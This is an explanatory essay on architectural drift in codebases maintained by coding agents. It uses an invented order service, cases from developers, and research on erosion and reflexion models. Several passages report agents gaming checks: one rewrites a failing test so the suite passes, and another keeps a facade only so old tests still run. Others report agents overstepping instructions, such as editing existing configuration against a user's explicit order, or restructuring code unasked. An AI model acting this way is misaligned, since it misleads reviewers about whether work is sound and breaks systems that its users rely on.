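# Architectural drift in long-running agentic coding: duplicated modules, broken layers and altered data models

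## What a codebase's architecture is, and why tests do not see it

Architectural drift is a growing gap between the structure that a software system's designers chose and the structure its code actually has. Programmers have known about the problem for decades, and it now also arises in the work of coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until they judge a task done. An agent may work on one codebase over hundreds of separate runs, with the tests passing at the end of each one. During those runs it can add a second function that does what an older one already does, a web page that queries the database directly although the design forbids it, or a database field that duplicates another. These changes need not cause errors immediately, and any problems come later, when somebody has to change the code.

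### What designers fix, and why

Software of any size consists of modules, which are parts of the code that each have one responsibility. A module's interface is the set of functions that other code may call. Everything else in the module is private, so a programmer can change it without changing code outside the module.

The classic argument for choosing the borders between modules with care is in Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). It compares two designs for a small program that takes lines of text, forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. The first design follows the steps of a flowchart. An input module stores the lines in memory, packed four characters to a machine word, and the modules for shifting, sorting and printing work directly on that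 storage. The second design gives the storage its own module, and all other code must call that module's functions to get, say, the third character of the second word of line five. Both designs work, but if packing four characters to a word turns out to be a bad choice, a programmer has to change every module in the first design and only the storage module in the second. Parnas called his criterion information hiding, meaning that each module hides from all the others one design decision that may well change.

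His case rests on a worked example rather than a measurement. He said a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, and he called his claim that the information-hiding design is easier to understand a subjective judgement. He also acknowledged that a naive implementation spends much of its time on calls between modules. Still, the core of his argument is close to arithmetic, because if ten pieces of code rely on a decision, changing that decision affects all ten.

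By this reasoning, data deserve the most care, because so much code relies on them. A data model is the set of entities, fields, relations and rules that a system uses to represent its subject. A shop's data model might contain customers and orders, with the rules that every order belongs to exactly one customer and that all amounts are whole cents. A schema formally defines such a model, in a database or in an interface between programs. If the schema has two fields for a customer's email address instead of one, all later code that changes the address must update both, or the two will no longer match.

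Designers also restrict which modules may depend on which. One module depends on another if it imports it, calls it or otherwise needs it. Designers often sort modules into layers, with the code that answers web requests at the top, the business rules below it and database access at the bottom. Each layer may call only the one directly beneath it. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026), a study of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents, gives a small example of such a restriction, in which only the code in one named folder may import the database library. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a much larger case, an internal product at OpenAI with about a million lines of code, all written by coding agents. Every business domain in the product has the same six layers, named Types, Config, Repo, Service, Runtime and UI. Dependencies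 may run through these layers in only one direction, and shared concerns such as authentication enter through a single interface.

Most of what programmers mean by architecture is a codebase's modules, interfaces, data model and permitted dependencies. *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (Perry and Wolf, 1992), which gave the field its vocabulary, defines an architecture as elements, form and rationale. The elements process data, hold data or connect other elements. The form is the set of constraints on the elements and their relationships, and the rationale is the reason for those constraints. Perry and Wolf add that, by default, the implementer may decide anything the architect does not constrain. An architecture is therefore a fairly short list of restrictions, and two teams could obey the same list and write very different code.

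Reading the code is therefore not enough to recover the architecture. The code contains the elements but only part of the form, because a dependency that the design forbids and one that it permits but nobody has needed yet are both absent from the code. The rationale may not be there at all. Researchers therefore distinguish the intended architecture, which the designers want, from the implemented architecture, which the code has. The two can differ from the start. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 dependency rules from instruction files in open-source projects and found that the code already broke 33 of them on the day they were written.

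### Programs that behave alike and differ in structure

A behavioural test runs a program on some input and compares the output with the expected one. Take a shop with a checkout page, which adds up the prices in a basket, and a catalogue page, which prints a label for each item. In Python its code might look like this:

```python
PRICES = {"tea": 300, "jam": 450}       # in cents

def price(item):
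    return PRICES[item]

def total(basket):                       # checkout page
    return sum(price(item) for item in basket)

def label(item):                         # catalogue page
    return f"{item}: {price(item)} cents"
```

Now take a variant that is the same except for the label, which reads the price table directly and skips the function `price`:

```python
def label(item):                         # catalogue page
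    return f"{item}: {PRICES[item]} cents"
```

The shop has two tests:

```python
assert total(["tea", "jam"]) == 750
assert label("tea") == "tea: 300 cents"
```

The original and the direct-read variant both pass, and further tests of the same sort would not separate them, because they return the same output for every basket and every item. More generally, let a test suite be a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and say that a program P passes if P(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. If another program Q satisfies Q(xᵢ) = P(xᵢ) for every i, then Q passes exactly when P does. The result depends only on the outputs, so the number of functions that read the price table cannot affect it. Adding pairs is worthwhile because it rules out more behaviours, but it does not single out one structure, since many programs can produce the same behaviour.

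The difference comes out at the next change. Suppose the shop puts jam on sale at 400 cents. A programmer adds a table of sale prices and edits the one function that the design provides for looking up prices:

```python
SALE = {"jam": 400}

def price(item):
    return SALE.get(item, PRICES[item])
```

In the original code, both pages now show 400 cents for jam. In the direct-read variant, the checkout charges 400 but the catalogue still prints 450. Once the programmer changes the expected total in the first test to 700, the suite passes for both versions, because the only label it checks is the one for tea. The direct-read variant had no bug before the sale, but it was written in a way that let a sensible edit create one.

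Parnas pointed out that his two systems might be identical once assembled into machine code. He still regarded them as substantially different, because people need other representations of a program to change and understand it. If the machine code is identical, no experiment on the running program can show which design it came from.

Some tests do check a program's internal connections. A test could replace `price` with a stand-in that always returns 1 and then look at the label. The direct-read variant would fail because its label ignores the stand-in. But such a test covers only the one connection its author had in mind. Another kind of automatic test, a conformance check, can compare the dependencies or schemas in the source code with stated rules without running the program. Once somebody has stated the rule that only `price` may use `PRICES`, the check could report every other function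 that does.

### What a coding agent has in front of it

A coding agent runs in a loop, which Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software around the model assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools the model may request, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the current folder and the task. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as printing a file, applying an edit or running the tests. If it requests a tool call, the software carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One task can take hundreds of these calls. The loop ends when the model returns a message without requesting another call.

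People usually call the software around the model the harness, but they define the term differently. Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, defines it as "the collection of instructions and tools", while Bolin uses it for the program that runs the loop. The broad sense, which covers the program, tools, instructions and limits, is the most convenient.

The loop Bolin describes has no step that compares the result with a design. If the model asks for a test run and the tests pass, the loop adds that result to the prompt as text, and the model can use it in its next output. Information about a broken layer enters the prompt only if a tool reports on layers, or if the model has read both the rule and the code that breaks it.

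According to *How Claude remembers your project*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Code agent, each session, or run of the agent, begins with a fresh context window, which is the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Two kinds of text carry over between sessions: the instruction file that people write for the project, and notes that the agent has saved, of which the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. The documentation describes both as context, not enforced configuration, so the agent can still break a written rule unless the team sets up a separate mechanism to block the action.

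Harnesses divide work into sessions differently. An engineer at Anthropic describes one that regularly cleared the context and started a new agent with a handoff file, and a later one that ran a whole build as a single session, automatically summarizing the earlier conversation to make room for more (compaction). How much work a session covers therefore depends on the harness, but months of work on a codebase will involve many sessions.

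In a new session, the agent can open files in the codebase, but it lacks whatever is in the files it has not opened and whatever nobody wrote down. Lopopolo writes that, for the agent, whatever it cannot access in context "effectively doesn't exist". His example is a chat discussion in which the team settled on an architectural pattern. If the repository has no trace of that discussion, the agent is in the same position as an employee who joins three months later. Ghimire and Damian also compare the agent to a new employee, but they note that a human newcomer builds up a picture of the system over weeks, by reading code and talking to colleagues, whereas a coding agent is a newcomer at the start of every session.

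In the shop example, an agent asked to add the catalogue label might open the file, find a table called `PRICES` and use it. This produces the direct-read variant, which passes both tests. You cannot tell from the finished code whether the agent missed the `price` function or read it and bypassed it.

### Erosion, drift and their neighbours

Perry and Wolf distinguish two ways an architecture decays, which they call erosion and drift. Erosion is due to violations of the architecture, which they compare to removing a load-bearing wall. Drift is due to insensitivity about the architecture. People add things without regard to the plan, and the architecture loses coherence and clarity of form. Drift in this narrow sense leads "more to inadaptability than to disasters", but it also makes erosion more likely, because an architecture is easier to violate once its form has become obscure.

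*Warnings* (2022), a later paper on how code reviewers spot such problems, makes the distinction easier to apply. It reserves erosion for direct violations of the intended architecture, and describes drift as the result of extensive changes that do not violate that architecture but add design decisions it does not include. The label's direct read of the price table is therefore erosion if the shop's designers had ruled that only `price` may read the table, and drift if they had made no such rule.

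In practice, people often don't distinguish drift from erosion. *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021), a study of what developers write in online communities, notes that people often call any divergence between the intended and the implemented architecture "erosion". Ghimire and Damian credit Perry and Wolf with a single concept of a growing gap that covers both terms. Lopopolo uses "architectural drift" for what his team's layer checks are meant to prevent, which Perry and Wolf would have called erosion. The broad sense suits the work of coding agents, where the rules are often unwritten and nobody can say whether a given change broke one. From here on, "architectural drift" means any growing gap between the intended and the implemented architecture, including violations. Older research uses "architecture erosion" for the same gap.

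A change of structure is not drift if the designers wanted it. *Understanding Software Architecture Erosion* (2021), a survey of the research literature, states that the intended architecture can evolve with new requirements, and that the term refers to the architecture people currently want, not the one they first documented. If the shop's team decides that the catalogue may read the price table for the sake of speed, and records the decision, the intended architecture has changed and the code conforms to it. Without the record, a later reader, human or agent, cannot tell a decision from an accident. Even with a record, it can be unclear whether the designers wanted the change. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which architects faced with a violation often changed the model and left the code as it was, which may mean that they had changed their minds or that they had given up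 on the original design.

Drift is also distinct from a bug, which is behaviour that departs from what the program should do. A codebase with no known bugs can still have drifted badly, and bugs also occur in codebases whose structure is sound. Drift also differs from untidy code inside a function. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, point out that a method with complex branching does not necessarily create a circular dependency between packages. They also note that measuring drift properly requires comparing the code with its intended architecture, which is unavailable for open-source projects at scale, so researchers count proxies for drift instead.

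People disagree about why coding agents open such gaps and how much the gaps matter. There are four main views, some of which are compatible. The first is that this is ordinary architecture erosion, which human teams have always produced, and agents just produce it faster. The second is that an agent duplicates a function or breaks a rule because the function or rule was never in its context. The third is that training and users reward finished tasks with passing tests, so an agent may leave a suitable function unused even after reading it. The fourth is that the gaps matter less than they used to, because clear structure served human maintainers and agents increasingly do the maintenance.

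## Four ways structure changes while tests stay green

Take an invented service that handles orders for a small shop. Coding agents build it over six sessions, and at the end of every session the whole test suite passes. After a correct start, the agents change its structure in four ways: they write a second version of an existing function, bypass a layer, alter definitions that other code relies on (a database table and a function's return type), and merge two modules. The service is only an illustration, though developers have described similar changes in real projects. Its designers chose three layers:

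```text
handlers/          web pages                      may call services
    orders.py
services/          business rules                 may call repositories
    orders.py      totals and shipping
    invoices.py    the text of invoices           may also call services/orders.py
    money.py       how the shop writes amounts    any service may call it
repositories/      stored data                    may call the database
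    orders.py
```

The design permits no other dependencies. Only repositories may access the database. `services/orders.py` may not call `services/invoices.py`, because the shop hopes to replace its invoicing code with a bought product.

The agent in session 1 keeps to all of this:

```python
# repositories/orders.py
def find(order_id):
    net_cents, status = db.execute(
        "SELECT net_cents, status FROM orders WHERE id = ?",
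        [order_id]).fetchone()
    return Order(Decimal(net_cents) / 100, status)

# services/orders.py
def total(order_id):                  # adds 10% tax, does not round
    return find(order_id).net * Decimal("1.10")

# services/money.py
def format_price(amount):             # rounds to whole cents
    return f"€{amount.quantize(Decimal('0.01'), ROUND_HALF_EVEN)}"

# services/invoices.py
def invoice(order_id):
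    return f"Order {order_id}, to pay: {format_price(total(order_id))}"
```

`ROUND_HALF_EVEN` rounds an amount exactly halfway between two cents to the even cent, so €5.445 becomes €5.44. Each order also has a `status` of `paid`, `shipped` or `cancelled`, which the shop's staff can change. The two tests use order 7, which costs €20.00 before tax. One checks that `total(7)` is 22, and the other checks that the invoice reads "Order 7, to pay: €22.00". Both tests pass, and the code matches the design.

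### A second price formatter

The task in session 2 is to show an order's total on its web page, "in the shop's currency". The agent searches the code for "currency" and finds nothing, because the existing function is `format_price` and no comment near it contains the word. So it writes a new function:

```python
# handlers/orders.py
def currency_text(amount):
    return "€" + str(round(amount, 2))

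def order_page(order_id):
    return f"Order {order_id}: {currency_text(total(order_id))}"
```

With Python's default settings, `round` also rounds half a cent to the nearest even cent, so the two functions return the same text for every amount. The new test checks for "Order 7: €22.00" and passes. This session added a second function that determines how the shop writes an amount, and neither function's file refers to the other.

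This is a parallel implementation, a second piece of code that does what other code in the codebase already does. It need not be a copy; `currency_text` and `format_price` have no lines in common. Fortin (2025), in *After months of coding with LLMs*, describes a cruder case that he found when he read the code Claude and the Cursor editor had written for him. Two service files with similar names, in the same directory, did nearly the same job. One parameter was named `WebAPIprovider` in one place and `webApi` in another, and several files declared the same method.

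The problem also turned up in a project with far better tests. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that each began without context. The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Carlini writes that code from language models often re-implements existing functions, and he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. He doesn't say how many duplicates there were, and some may have appeared because two agents wrote the same helper at the same time.

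Reimplementing existing code is sometimes the right choice. Lopopolo says his team had Codex write a helper for running tasks concurrently, instead of using a public package, because the team wanted one that fitted its own monitoring code. The helper duplicates code outside the codebase, so there is still only one version inside it to change. Within the codebase, the team's rule is to prefer shared utilities over hand-written helpers.

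### A query in the wrong layer

Session 3 adds a page that lists a customer's orders, leaving out the cancelled ones. The agent puts everything the page needs into one new file:

```python
# handlers/customers.py
def customer_page(customer_id):
    rows = db.execute(
        "SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ? AND status != 'cancelled'",
        [customer_id])
    return "Your orders: " + ", ".join(str(row[0]) for row in rows)
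```

The test stores two orders, one of them cancelled, and checks that the page lists only the other. It passes because the database returns the same rows regardless of which file contains the query. Before this change, table and column names appeared only under `repositories/`, so a programmer could rename a column or move the orders to a different database by editing only that folder. Now those changes can also require editing the query outside it.

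A layer bypass is a dependency that, like this one, skips or reverses the permitted order of layers. It can also begin with a function in the wrong folder. *ContextCov* (2026), which presents a tool that turns instruction files into automatic checks, gives a hypothetical example from the code editor VS Code. An agent adds a function that tidies up file paths and puts it in `src/vs/workbench/common/`, next to the code that will call it. VS Code's rules require such utilities to be in `src/vs/base/`, the lowest layer. The function works equally well in either folder, but code in the lowest layer may not call the layers above it. If a later agent needs the function in the lowest layer, it must move the function, break the rule or write a second version.

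The shop's documents are now wrong as well. If one says that only repositories touch the database, a later agent that relies on it will rename a column, update the repositories and leave the customer page broken. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) calls this silent drift. Developers update the code but put off updating the specification, and usually never do it. Neither linters (programs that scan source code for suspect patterns) nor the automatic checks on each change flag the mismatch. This is true of off-the-shelf checks, but Lopopolo's team uses custom linters, written by Codex, that reject forbidden dependencies.

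### A second field, and a changed return type

In session 4, customers get a button to cancel an order. The agent doesn't use the existing `status` field and adds a column to the table:

```python
# change to the database schema:
#   ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN is_cancelled INTEGER DEFAULT 0

# repositories/orders.py
def cancel(order_id):
    db.execute("UPDATE orders SET is_cancelled = 1 WHERE id = ?", [order_id])
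```

It also changes the order page to show "Cancelled" when the new field is 1. The query is in the right layer this time, and the code is easy to read. But an order now has two fields that record whether it is cancelled, and they can disagree:

| `status` | `is_cancelled` | Order page | Customer page |
|---|---|---|---|
| paid | 0 | normal | lists the order |
| paid | 1 | "Cancelled" | lists the order |
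| cancelled | 0 | normal | omits the order |
| cancelled | 1 | "Cancelled" | omits the order |

The two middle rows are contradictions, and both will occur. A customer who cancels with the button produces the second row, and staff who cancel by changing `status` produce the third. The service already has a bug, but the suite still passes because the new test presses the button and checks the order page, while the test from session 3 sets `status` and checks the customer page. No test presses the button and then checks the customer page. The design had a single field for the state of an order, which made these contradictions impossible to store.

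Session 5 changes an interface. The order page should now show the tax separately, but `total` returns a single amount that includes it. The agent makes `total` return a dictionary with the price, the tax and the sum. It then edits both callers, `invoice` and `order_page`, and the test:

```python
assert total(7) == Decimal("22.00")                 # before
assert total(7)["with_tax"] == Decimal("22.00")     # after
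```

This time the suite did contain a test that would have failed, but it passes because the agent rewrote it. Editing a test is reasonable when the requirement behind it has changed. Here the page only needed one more number, which a new function `tax` could have returned. Instead, the agent changed `total`, so callers can no longer rely on it to return one amount. Suppose the shop's accountants have a script in their own repository that calls `total` for each of the day's orders and adds up the results. The agent couldn't see that script, which will fail the next time it runs because it will try to add dictionaries.

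Conversely, an agent can keep an old interface just for the tests. The software consultancy madewithlove asked Codex to break up a "god object", a class that does far too much of a program's work. Codex produced the right files, class names and tests, but one of the new classes had taken over too much of the old one's work. The old interface also remained as a 1,081-line facade, a set of functions that existed only so the tests could keep calling them.

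Tests do little to catch a poor interface, even one that nobody has changed. *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI* is a developer's account of writing syntaqlite, a set of tools for the SQLite database, mostly with Claude Code. The developer spent several days fixing by hand problems in the public interface that any experienced engineer would have avoided, and blames the lack of any test or objective measure for whether an interface is pleasant to use. Agents can also guess which fields exist in data and build on the guess, so Lopopolo's team requires code to validate data where it enters the system or use typed interfaces.

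### Two modules become one

The task in session 6 is to email the invoice when an order ships. The shipping code is in `services/orders.py` and now needs `invoice`, but `services/invoices.py` already imports `total` from `services/orders.py`. Two Python modules that import functions from each other typically fail to load. The agent avoids this by moving everything from `invoices.py` into `orders.py`. It then deletes the empty file and updates the imports in the tests.

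All tests pass because every function still returns what it returned before. But the rules for orders are now mixed with the invoicing code. If the shop buys an invoicing product, somebody will have to work out which parts of the merged file belong to invoices, without the import lines that used to mark calls between the two modules. A small third module that ships the order and then sends the invoice would have added the feature and kept the other two separate.

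The merger also removes a warning sign. As one proxy for drift, researchers count architectural smells, which are suspect patterns in the dependency graph, such as two modules that depend on each other. If the agent had managed to make the two files import each other, a tool could have reported the cycle, but the merger leaves no cycle to report. Ghimire and Damian cite Larsen and Moghaddam's finding that the number of architectural smells did not change after Java projects adopted agents. A tool that looks only for cycles would likewise find nothing in this service after any of its six sessions.

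Restructuring that nobody asked for sometimes causes an obvious failure. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched the issues that users had filed on GitHub about coding models and tools, and confirmed 547 safety failures. In one, a user told the agent to add new code without modifying any existing code, but the agent changed a configuration file and the system failed to start. Users file issues about failures they notice, so this collection probably contains few mergers like the one in session 6. The study rates unjustified refactoring (restructuring code without good reason) 2 on a severity scale of 1 to 5, as a maintainability problem. That seems fair for the immediate effect, but the score can't reflect the extra work the restructuring will add to the next hundred changes.

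Planet Argon's *When Agentic Coding Goes Off the Rails* describes a subtler case in a web application. During a refactor, an agent removed a series of callbacks, functions that the framework runs automatically on certain events. They looked redundant, and removing them made the code tidier. But they supported a customer notification workflow linked to a rarely used reporting process elsewhere in the application. Planet Argon is a consultancy that sells reviews of AI-generated code, so it has a commercial interest in such stories, but it is plausible that an agent would miss a reason for the callbacks that lay outside the code it was tidying.

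### The seventh change

After the sixth session, the shop's accountant asks for a new rounding rule, under which half a cent always goes up. An agent searches for "price", finds `format_price` and replaces `ROUND_HALF_EVEN` with `ROUND_HALF_UP`. It adds a test with order 8, which costs €4.95 before tax:

```text
price before tax                                           4.950
10% tax                                                    0.495
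total                                                      5.445

invoice     format_price     half a cent goes up           €5.45
web page    currency_text    half a cent goes to even      €5.44
```

The customer sees €5.44 on the screen and gets an invoice for €5.45. At a tax rate of 10%, this happens whenever the price before tax ends in 15, 35, 55, 75 or 95 cents, which is five of the hundred possible endings.

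The suite passes again because the new test checks only the invoice, and the web page test uses order 7, whose total is a whole number of cents. More thorough testing of the page in session 2 would not have helped. A test of order 8 would have expected €5.44, which was correct then and is still what the page prints. Only a test that compares the page with the invoice would fail, and there is little reason to write one unless you suspect that the two amounts come from different functions.

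### How visible each change is, and how to undo it

A reviewer usually sees a change as a diff, a list of the lines it adds and removes. The four forms differ in how visible they are in a diff, how they spread, and what makes them hard to repair.

| Form | In the diff | How it spreads | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel implementation | looks like ordinary new code | new callers pick either version | redirect the callers and delete one version |
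| Layer bypass | one import or query in the wrong folder | later code imitates it | move the query to a repository |
| Data-model or interface change | a short addition to the schema, or edits to every caller and test | all code that uses the data or the interface, even in other repositories, and every stored row | restore the old code, then repair stored rows and any outside callers that have adapted |
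| Unrequested restructuring | large and hard to read | new calls across the old border | simple at first, harder with each later edit |

The parallel implementation is the hardest to spot, because a reviewer must know that `format_price` exists to object to `currency_text`, and a diff omits unchanged files. The layer bypass appears in the diff as a line of SQL under `handlers/`, so the reviewer only has to remember the rule. The new column is just as visible, but it looks harmless unless the reviewer thinks of `status`. A merger is obvious, but Git normally shows a moved function as lines removed from one file and added to another, so a reviewer can easily miss a small edit among three hundred moved lines.

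Reviewers may also get worse at noticing these changes over time. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) argues that agents aim for locally correct code while the system drifts from its overall design, and that supervisors become less able to notice departures as they understand less of the code. In the shop, a reviewer who let the second formatter through in session 2 may later take it for the standard one.

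Forbidden patterns spread partly through imitation. Lopopolo reports that Codex replicates patterns it finds in the repository, including poor ones. An agent adding a fourth page to the shop may use `handlers/customers.py` as a model and copy its direct query. By then the code contains several such queries, and the rule against them may be in a document that the agent hasn't opened.

Most of these changes are easy to undo early on. Merging two formatters takes minutes while they return the same text. After the seventh change, somebody has to find out whether the difference between them is deliberate before merging them. Undoing the merge of `orders.py` and `invoices.py` takes one Git command on the first day, but it becomes a substantial task after twenty further edits to the merged file.

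A team can also throw the code away if nothing outside it depends on it. In January 2026, syntaqlite's developer did this after Claude Code had done almost all the design and programming for about a month. The program worked and had more than 500 tests, but its functions were in seemingly random files, some of them several thousand lines long. The developer judged that many of the tests could be reused, discarded the program and started again. The tests checked behaviour, which the rewrite could keep, and almost none of the structure. The program had not yet been released, so no users' programs or stored data depended on it.

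The shop doesn't have that freedom with its orders. Suppose the cancel button goes live on Monday, and 40 customers use it before the team notices the second field on Friday. Git can restore the old code, but it doesn't change the rows in the database. The old code reads only `status`, which is still `paid` for any of the 40 orders not yet sent, so the warehouse would send them. Deleting the `is_cancelled` column would be worse, because it holds the only record of the cancellations.

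The team could instead set `status` to `cancelled` wherever `is_cancelled` is 1. This is the right repair for orders that are still `paid`, but some orders will be `shipped` with `is_cancelled` set to 1. Some of these customers cancelled in time, but the warehouse, which looks at `status`, sent the parcel anyway. Others cancelled after the parcel had left. The shop may owe refunds to the first group but not the second. The two fields don't show which group an order belongs to, so somebody will have to check the emails and delivery records for each of these orders.

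## The view that this is ordinary architecture erosion at higher speed

People wrote near-duplicate functions and bypassed interfaces long before language models could program. If agents do these things for the same reasons, and the damage builds up faster only because agents make more changes, then decades of research on architecture erosion already explain most of what went wrong in the shop's order service.

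### Decay before coding agents

*A model of large program development* (Belady and Lehman, 1976) states as a law that the "unstructuredness" of a system increases with time unless somebody does specific work to maintain or reduce it. The law does not depend on who edits the code, so on its face it covers agents too. It is hard to refute, because whenever a system keeps its structure, one can reply that somebody must have done the work.

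Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, presents his laws as the product of quantitative studies of several systems. But in a journal article of the same year, he denies that they are immutable laws of nature, since a program doesn't change by itself. "People do the work", he writes, and they do it in response to things like fault reports and user requests. His laws describe how people and their organisations behave, so it is an assumption that they also apply to agents.

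Parnas's 1994 conference talk *Software Aging* describes how the decay happens. A program's designer usually has a simple concept in mind. Then someone who doesn't understand that concept makes a change that contradicts it. Parnas called such changes "ignorant surgery". After one, programmers have to know both the original rules and the exceptions. After many, the designers no longer understand the program, and the people who made the changes never did. In the shop, the customer page's direct query is one such exception.

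Parnas also explains why programs grow. The easiest way to add a feature is to add new code, because changing existing code requires understanding it. This fits how `currency_text` came to exist next to `format_price`. He says that when people document old software systematically, they often find "duplicate or almost alike functions", but he gives no counts, and the talk is based on his experience.

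Later researchers counted architectural smells as a stand-in for erosion. Sas, Avgeriou and Uyumaz (2022) tracked smells in nine industrial C and C++ projects, over more than 30 releases of each and more than two years of development. According to Larsen and Moghaddam, research by Sas and colleagues shows that smells persist, compound and resist removal, and Gnoyke and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 485 releases of 14 open-source systems. Smell counts don't measure how far the code has departed from what its designers wanted. But these studies show that human codebases tend to get worse even without agents, so it would be a mistake to blame agents for every smell that appears after a team adopts them.

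### Matching the causes to agents

The cause of ordinary erosion that most closely matches drift in agentic coding is lost knowledge. *Characterizing real-time reflexion-based architecture recovery* (Ali, Rosik and Buckley) says that code can diverge from its design because programmers, possibly new ones, lack architectural awareness. *Architectural Degradation* (Ahmad, Su and colleagues, 2026), a review of 284 studies, reports that an earlier review of open-source projects reached a similar conclusion. A coding agent is like a new programmer in every session.

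When programmers leave a company, somebody usually remains who remembers why, for example, the invoicing code is separate, and a new programmer can ask them. Ghimire and Damian point out that a person who reads about a folder that doesn't exist will notice and ask someone, whereas an agent may act on the text without asking.

Undocumented decisions affect people and agents in much the same way. Parnas complained that documentation which seems clear to its authors is "as clear as mud" to a maintainer six months later, and that it often covers the same topic twice, inconsistently. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of 395 developers in which architecture documentation was mostly incomplete, informal and outdated. *The Loss of Architectural Knowledge during System Evolution*, an industrial case study, reports that developers on one system can have different ideas of its intended architecture.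 When they do, no document can give an agent the right answer, because the team has not agreed on one.

Agents have one advantage over human maintainers. Parnas observed that maintenance programmers ignore documentation because it is inaccurate, whereas an agent's harness loads the project's instruction file in every session, whether or not the file is accurate. Ghimire and Damian found 33 dependency rules that were already broken on the day they were written, and nearly all stayed broken. Older code usually caused the violation, so an agent that reads both the rule and the code gets contradictory guidance.

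Of the usual explanations for erosion, deadline pressure applies least well to agents. In Parnas's account, programmers skip designing for change because they are eager to get the first version working or to meet a deadline, and their managers give future maintenance costs a low priority. An agent has no release date to meet, though its harness may limit its time or tokens. A hurried programmer also tends to know which shortcuts she took and can return to them after the release. *Understanding Software Architecture Erosion* distinguishes such deliberate shortcuts from violations that people commit without noticing. When an agent takes a shortcut, it won't know about it in the next session unless it left a note. Deadlines still put pressure on the people who supervise agents, and they may approve changes they haven't read.

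Parnas wrote that designers tend to mimic designs they have seen, and Lopopolo reports the same of Codex. But a human team usually includes people with different habits, and a colleague may object to a pattern that its author thinks is normal. Sessions of the same agent share a model, so they are less likely to differ in this way. Ghimire and Damian, discussing the use of language models to label data, cite a study of more than 350 models whose errors were strongly correlated, even across providers. If design mistakes are also correlated, a second agent reviewing the first one's work would catch fewer of them than a second person would.

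### What speed alone can do

The open-source review that Ahmad and colleagues cite also lists frequent modifications and rapid evolution among the causes of erosion. Agents increase both directly, which can do serious harm even if each change is as good as a person's.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a team makes 40 changes a week, 5% of which break an architectural rule, and repairs two violations a week. The changes add two violations a week, so the backlog stays constant. If the team then adopts agents and makes 200 changes a week, with the same violation rate and the same number of repairs, it adds ten violations a week and the backlog grows by eight a week, or 416 a year. In general, with *n* changes a week, a probability *p* that a change breaks a rule, and *c* repairs a week, the backlog grows by *pn* − *c* a week, so a stable codebase can start to decay when only *n* increases.

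The same formula suggests that the answer is to raise *c* as well. This is Lehman's "specific work", and agents can do some of it. Whether a team will bother is less certain, because *Understanding Software Architecture Erosion* notes that erosion may have an "incubation period" in which the system still performs well. Parnas advised the industry to slow its rapid pace of development, but people who bought coding agents to go faster are unlikely to want to do that.

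### Finding violations with a reflexion model

A team can only repair the violations it knows about. One established way to find them is a reflexion model, which compares a drawing of the intended architecture with the dependencies in the code. Buckley, Ali and colleagues (2015), in *Real-Time Reflexion Modelling in Architecture Reconciliation*, describe the procedure, which comes down to four steps:

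1. The architect draws the intended dependency graph, with a box for each module and an arrow for each permitted dependency.
2. A tool parses the source code and lists which files depend on which.
3. The architect maps each file to a box.
4. The tool turns every dependency between files into an arrow between their boxes, ignoring those within a single box, and compares the result with the drawing.

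An arrow in both the drawing of the intended architecture and the graph of the real code is convergent. An arrow only in the code is divergent, and one only in the drawing is absent.

We can model the shop as six boxes: Handlers, Orders, Invoices, Money, Repositories and Database. Both files in `handlers/` belong to Handlers, and each file in `services/` has its own box. The design permits nine arrows. We assume the cancel button from session 4 reaches the repository through `services/orders.py`, as the design requires.

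| Arrow | After session 3 | After session 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers → Orders | convergent | convergent |
| Handlers → Invoices | absent | absent |
| Handlers → Money | absent | absent |
| Orders → Money | absent | convergent |
| Orders → Repositories | convergent | convergent |
| Invoices → Orders | convergent | absent |
| Invoices → Money | convergent | absent |
| Invoices → Repositories | absent | absent |
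| Repositories → Database | convergent | convergent |
| Handlers → Database (not permitted) | divergent | divergent |

An architect can easily find the layer bypass by following the divergent arrow to the query in `handlers/customers.py`. The merger in session 6 is harder to see. The shipping code now calls the invoicing code, which the design forbids, but the call produces no arrow because both are in the file mapped to Orders. The diagram shows only that the Invoices box is now empty and that its two arrows have changed from convergent to absent. Mapping individual functions to boxes would have shown the call as a divergent arrow from Orders to Invoices.

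The graph also gives a weak sign of the second price formatter, because no arrow runs from Handlers to Money even though a web page prints a price. But the arrow from Handlers to Invoices is missing too, because nobody has built an invoice page. Buckley and colleagues note that such absences may only mean that the software is incomplete, so few architects would investigate. The graph doesn't show the duplicate `is_cancelled` column or the changed return type of `total`, because it doesn't include fields or types.

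### What architects do with the violations

Buckley and colleagues also ran the industrial study behind Ghimire and Damian's remark that architects often change the model instead of the code. It covered five Java systems of 38,000 to 2.2 million lines at four financial services companies. The participants were four architects and one senior developer from a team without an architect. Each spent one to two hours comparing all or part of a system with its design, using a tool that updated the reflexion model as they worked.

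The researchers found 20 divergent arrows in the sessions, a couple of which came from mapping mistakes. Some represented a handful of dependencies in the code, while three arrows in one banking system represented 1,156. When the researchers interviewed the participants again four to seven months later, nobody had removed more than half of the violations, two had removed none, and nobody planned to deal with the rest.

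"Removed" is a generous term here because it includes redrawing the model so that the arrow is no longer a violation. Three participants did that, and only one changed any code. He redirected a small group of calls to an existing interface because that violation particularly offended him. Five people and 20 arrows are too few to estimate a general removal rate, but the interviews help explain the participants' reasons.

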